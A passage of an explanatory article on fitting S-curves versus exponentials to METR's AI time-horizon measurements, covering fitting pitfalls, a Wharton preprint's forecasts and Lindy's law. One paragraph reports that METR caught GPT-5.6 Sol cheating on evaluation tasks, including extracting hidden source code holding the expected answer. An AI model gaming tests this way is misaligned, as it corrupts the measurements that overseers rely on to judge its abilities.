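where *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the initial growth rate and *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date of the inflection point. At the inflection point the exponential term equals 1, so *y* is exactly half the ceiling.

Long before *t*<sub>0</sub>, the exponential term is much larger than 1 and the formula is close to

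*y* ≈ *L*e<sup>−*kt*<sub>0</sub></sup> × e<sup>*kt*</sup>

Long before its inflection, an S-curve (logistic) with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and inflection date *t*<sub>0</sub> is approximately *L*e<sup>*k*(*t*−*t*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>, which is an ordinary exponential. We can estimate *k* and the combination *L*e<sup>−*kt*<sub>0</sub></sup> from early data, but not *L* and *t*<sub>0</sub> separately, because a low ceiling with an early inflection can give the same value as a high ceiling with a late one.

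These three curves all start at 1 and have the same initial tendency to double every two years:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 8 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 12 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 16 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

After four years the lowest curve is only 3 percent below the highest, although their ceilings differ by a factor of ten or more. A logistic curve falls short of its initial exponential by the fraction *y*/*L*, so at one-tenth of its ceiling it is 10 percent below the exponential. With 10 percent errors, the ceiling's effect is hardly visible before that point, and a slightly lower growth rate could also explain the difference.

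Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem with the equation that produces the logistic curve:

d*y*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *y*/*L*)*y*

The damping term in brackets slows growth as *y* approaches the ceiling *L*. It is close to 1 while *y* is small, so early measurements constrain *k* well but barely constrain *L*, and the reverse is true after the inflection point.

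The real damping may also follow some other rule. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow as pure exponentials until they reach half their ceiling and only then start to slow. Even perfect measurements from the exponential stretch could not reveal the ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics that differed in people's immunity and in how long infected people took to become contagious. Case numbers were the same for about 18 days and then diverged sharply, because the people infected first were not typical of the rest. METR's record could be unrepresentative in a similar way, since most of its tasks can be scored by a program. Progress on those tasks may be a poor guide to when progress on tasks that require judgment will slow.

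A logistic curve fitted to data from before the inflection point tends to wrongly place the inflection near the date of the forecast and the ceiling near twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues think something like this happened when "peak oil" forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak in world production while production kept rising. They suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower limit, at least if the damping builds up steadily.

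In one experiment, researchers took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of an S-curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results make the method look more accurate than it is, because it started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so its average estimate was already 1 before it used any data.

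In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, John D. Cook generated 16 points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. He added small errors (a standard deviation of 0.05) and used a standard program to fit a logistic curve to the points. He planned to do this 1,000 times for each range of data.

| Data from time −5 up to | Height of the curve by then | Estimates of the ceiling |
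|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% of the ceiling | The program found no solution |
| 0 (the inflection point) | 50% | The program found no solution |
| 2 | 88% | 0.83 to 1.70 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.90 to 1.18 |

Even when the curve was 88 percent of the way to its ceiling, some estimates of the ceiling were 70 percent too high. Where the program had failed to converge, adding more points from the same range didn't help. A reader of Cook's post tried a different method on 10,000 points from the early part of the curve. It estimated the growth rate to within about 10 percent but couldn't determine the ceiling. All of these fits assume we know the curve is logistic, and we never know that for AI.

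### An S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, preprint dated 9 February 2026) fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. It puts the inflection point on 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had also tried an S-curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

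The disagreement comes mainly from the scale. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizon itself. Both methods minimise squared errors, but they weight the same models very differently. If a curve misses a two-hour horizon by 20 percent, the error is 24 minutes, or 576 when squared. If it misses GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon by a factor of two, the squared error is only about 12. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-4 miss counts about 14 times as much as the two-hour miss. The fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on models released since late 2024 and hardly at all on those from the previous five years.

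Fitting the logarithm of the horizon is better here than fitting the horizon in minutes, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. GPT-5's estimate could be off by more than an hour and a half in either direction, so a curve that typically passes within five minutes of such estimates is partly fitting noise.

Ge and colleagues' second model splits ability into two components. The base component is what a model can do without reasoning at length, and the reasoning component is what training in step-by-step reasoning adds. They write the horizon as

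*h* = *γ*<sub>1</sub> × *b*(*t*) × (1 + *γ*<sub>2</sub> *r*(*t*))

where *b* is the base component, *r* is the reasoning component (zero for models without it), and *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> set their sizes. In the main version *b* and *r* are both logistic curves. The inflection point of the base component comes out at 21 November 2024, and that of the reasoning component at 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the single curve's.

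One view is that a technology improves fastest soon after its introduction. Bigger models and more data drove AI's growth at first, but scaling them became too expensive, and reasoning became the main driver from late 2024. If the gains from each source multiply together, overall growth can look exponential for as long as new sources keep arriving. Kurzweil expected new technologies to keep replacing old ones in much the same way, but Ge and colleagues reply that nothing guarantees the next breakthrough.

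They prove a theorem about a simplified model, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates, so it falls each time a component levels off. On a logarithmic chart, the product can therefore only flatten. METR's line has bent upwards since 2024, if it has bent at all. The fitted model can also bend upwards, because its formula includes a "1 +". Like the constant in the earlier example, this means the reasoning component has little effect on the total while it is small.

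Ge and colleagues compare the fits by their average squared error. The square root of this is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | Successes and failures on tasks | 204 | 14 minutes |
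| Two components, both flexible curves (splines) | Successes and failures on tasks | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | Successes and failures on tasks | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve is the only curve in the table fitted to minimise this error, so it was bound to do well. Its lead is far too large for a penalty on its extra parameter to remove, but the last row shows how misleading the comparison can be. The two-component exponential becomes a single exponential when its reasoning part is set to zero, so it should fit at least as well as METR's single exponential. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something else.

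They acknowledge most of this. They write that the comparison isn't fair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their models have more parameters than METR's. They add that the assumption that components multiply still needs validation, and that two components leave out much of what drives progress. They call continued exponential growth plausible and present their forecast as an alternative rather than a refutation.

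The version accepted as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, has a less careful title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, although the aim stated in its abstract is still to show that exponential forecasts are fragile.

### How the forecasts turned out

The single curve can be checked against later models, because its ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the inflection point. Its horizon is 214 minutes on METR's current tasks, which METR says is 55 percent higher than on the older set that Ge and colleagues used, so its horizon on the older set is 138 minutes. The curve was lower at the inflection point in June than in August, so its ceiling can't be much above twice GPT-5's horizon, which is 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours.

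| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Compared with a 4.6-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (older tasks) | 1.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.6× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 3.5× |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week (40 hours) | 9× |

Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached the single S-curve's ceiling when the preprint appeared, but its confidence interval is too wide for this to prove much by itself. The later models were measured on the newer tasks, which may give longer horizons. Raising the ceiling by 55 percent to allow for this brings it to 7.1 hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are well above 7.1 hours, so the single S-curve no longer fits.

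The two-component forecast is harder to judge. It stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off afterwards, so no earlier result could distinguish the two forecasts. By then METR's measurements were becoming unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Fithian notes that METR's original chart ended with Mythos in May.

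By a rough calculation, the forecast levels off at a horizon of around 12 to 14 hours, or about 20 on the newer tasks. If GPT-5's 138-minute horizon had kept doubling every seven months, METR's original rate, it would have been about six hours in June 2026. The reasoning component reaches its inflection point that month and could at most double afterward. The base component was already long past its own, so the forecast as a whole has room for little more than one further doubling.

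GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of 40 hours is about twice as long. Horizons rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 40 hours in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months, with no sign of levelling off. The two-component model therefore probably failed too, but the evidence is weaker than for the single curve, because Faisal takes the 40-hour figure from a news report and METR estimated how long people would need for the very long tasks it added. A slowdown that started in late 2026 would also be hard to see yet.

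### How long should a trend last?

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the writer Scott Alexander ridiculed the Wharton team's S-curve, ranking it first in a "hall of fame" of premature forecasts that a trend would level off. The runners-up are official forecasts, repeated year after year, that growth in solar power would level off, and United Nations forecasts that birth rates were about to stop falling.

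Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually ends. His example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stuck at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. But he objects when people use this fact to predict that growth will end at a convenient moment, usually the present.

He argues that the best way to forecast the end is to understand the process. Somebody who can't do that should fall back on Lindy's law, which says that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a trend *T* years old ends within another *x* years is

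*x* / (*T* + *x*)

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so *T* is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent, and it has an even chance of lasting at least another seven. Seven years is the median, not the average as he calls it. Under this formula a few trends last so long that the average is infinite.

The answer depends heavily on the starting date:

| The trend starts in | Years so far | Median time left | Chance of ending within two years |
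|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 (deep learning wins ImageNet) | 14 | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019 (Alexander's choice) | 7 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 (METR's faster growth) | 2 | 2 years | 50% |

Alexander's wording supports the last row, at least for METR's chart, because he counts the time since the trend last changed shape. The rule also doesn't predict whether the next change will be a plateau, a return to the slower growth before 2024 or a further acceleration.

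Another weakness is that Lindy's law assumes we encounter the trend at a random moment in its life. People argue about AI now because it has just improved a great deal, so this may not be a random moment. Sandberg and colleagues accept that a rule of this kind can apply to the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known, but they urge caution. Alexander's examples are also selective, because he collected forecasts that called the end of a trend too early, and it would be easy to compile a similar list of people who extrapolated for too long.

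His argument is stronger when he asks anyone who predicts a plateau to give a model of what will cause it. The same demand applies to people who predict another seven years of growth. Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics, because information about the damping that slows growth has to come from outside the early data. For AI, one such piece of information is Epoch AI's estimate that training runs will reach their longest useful length around 2027, which can't be derived from a curve fitted to past time horizons.
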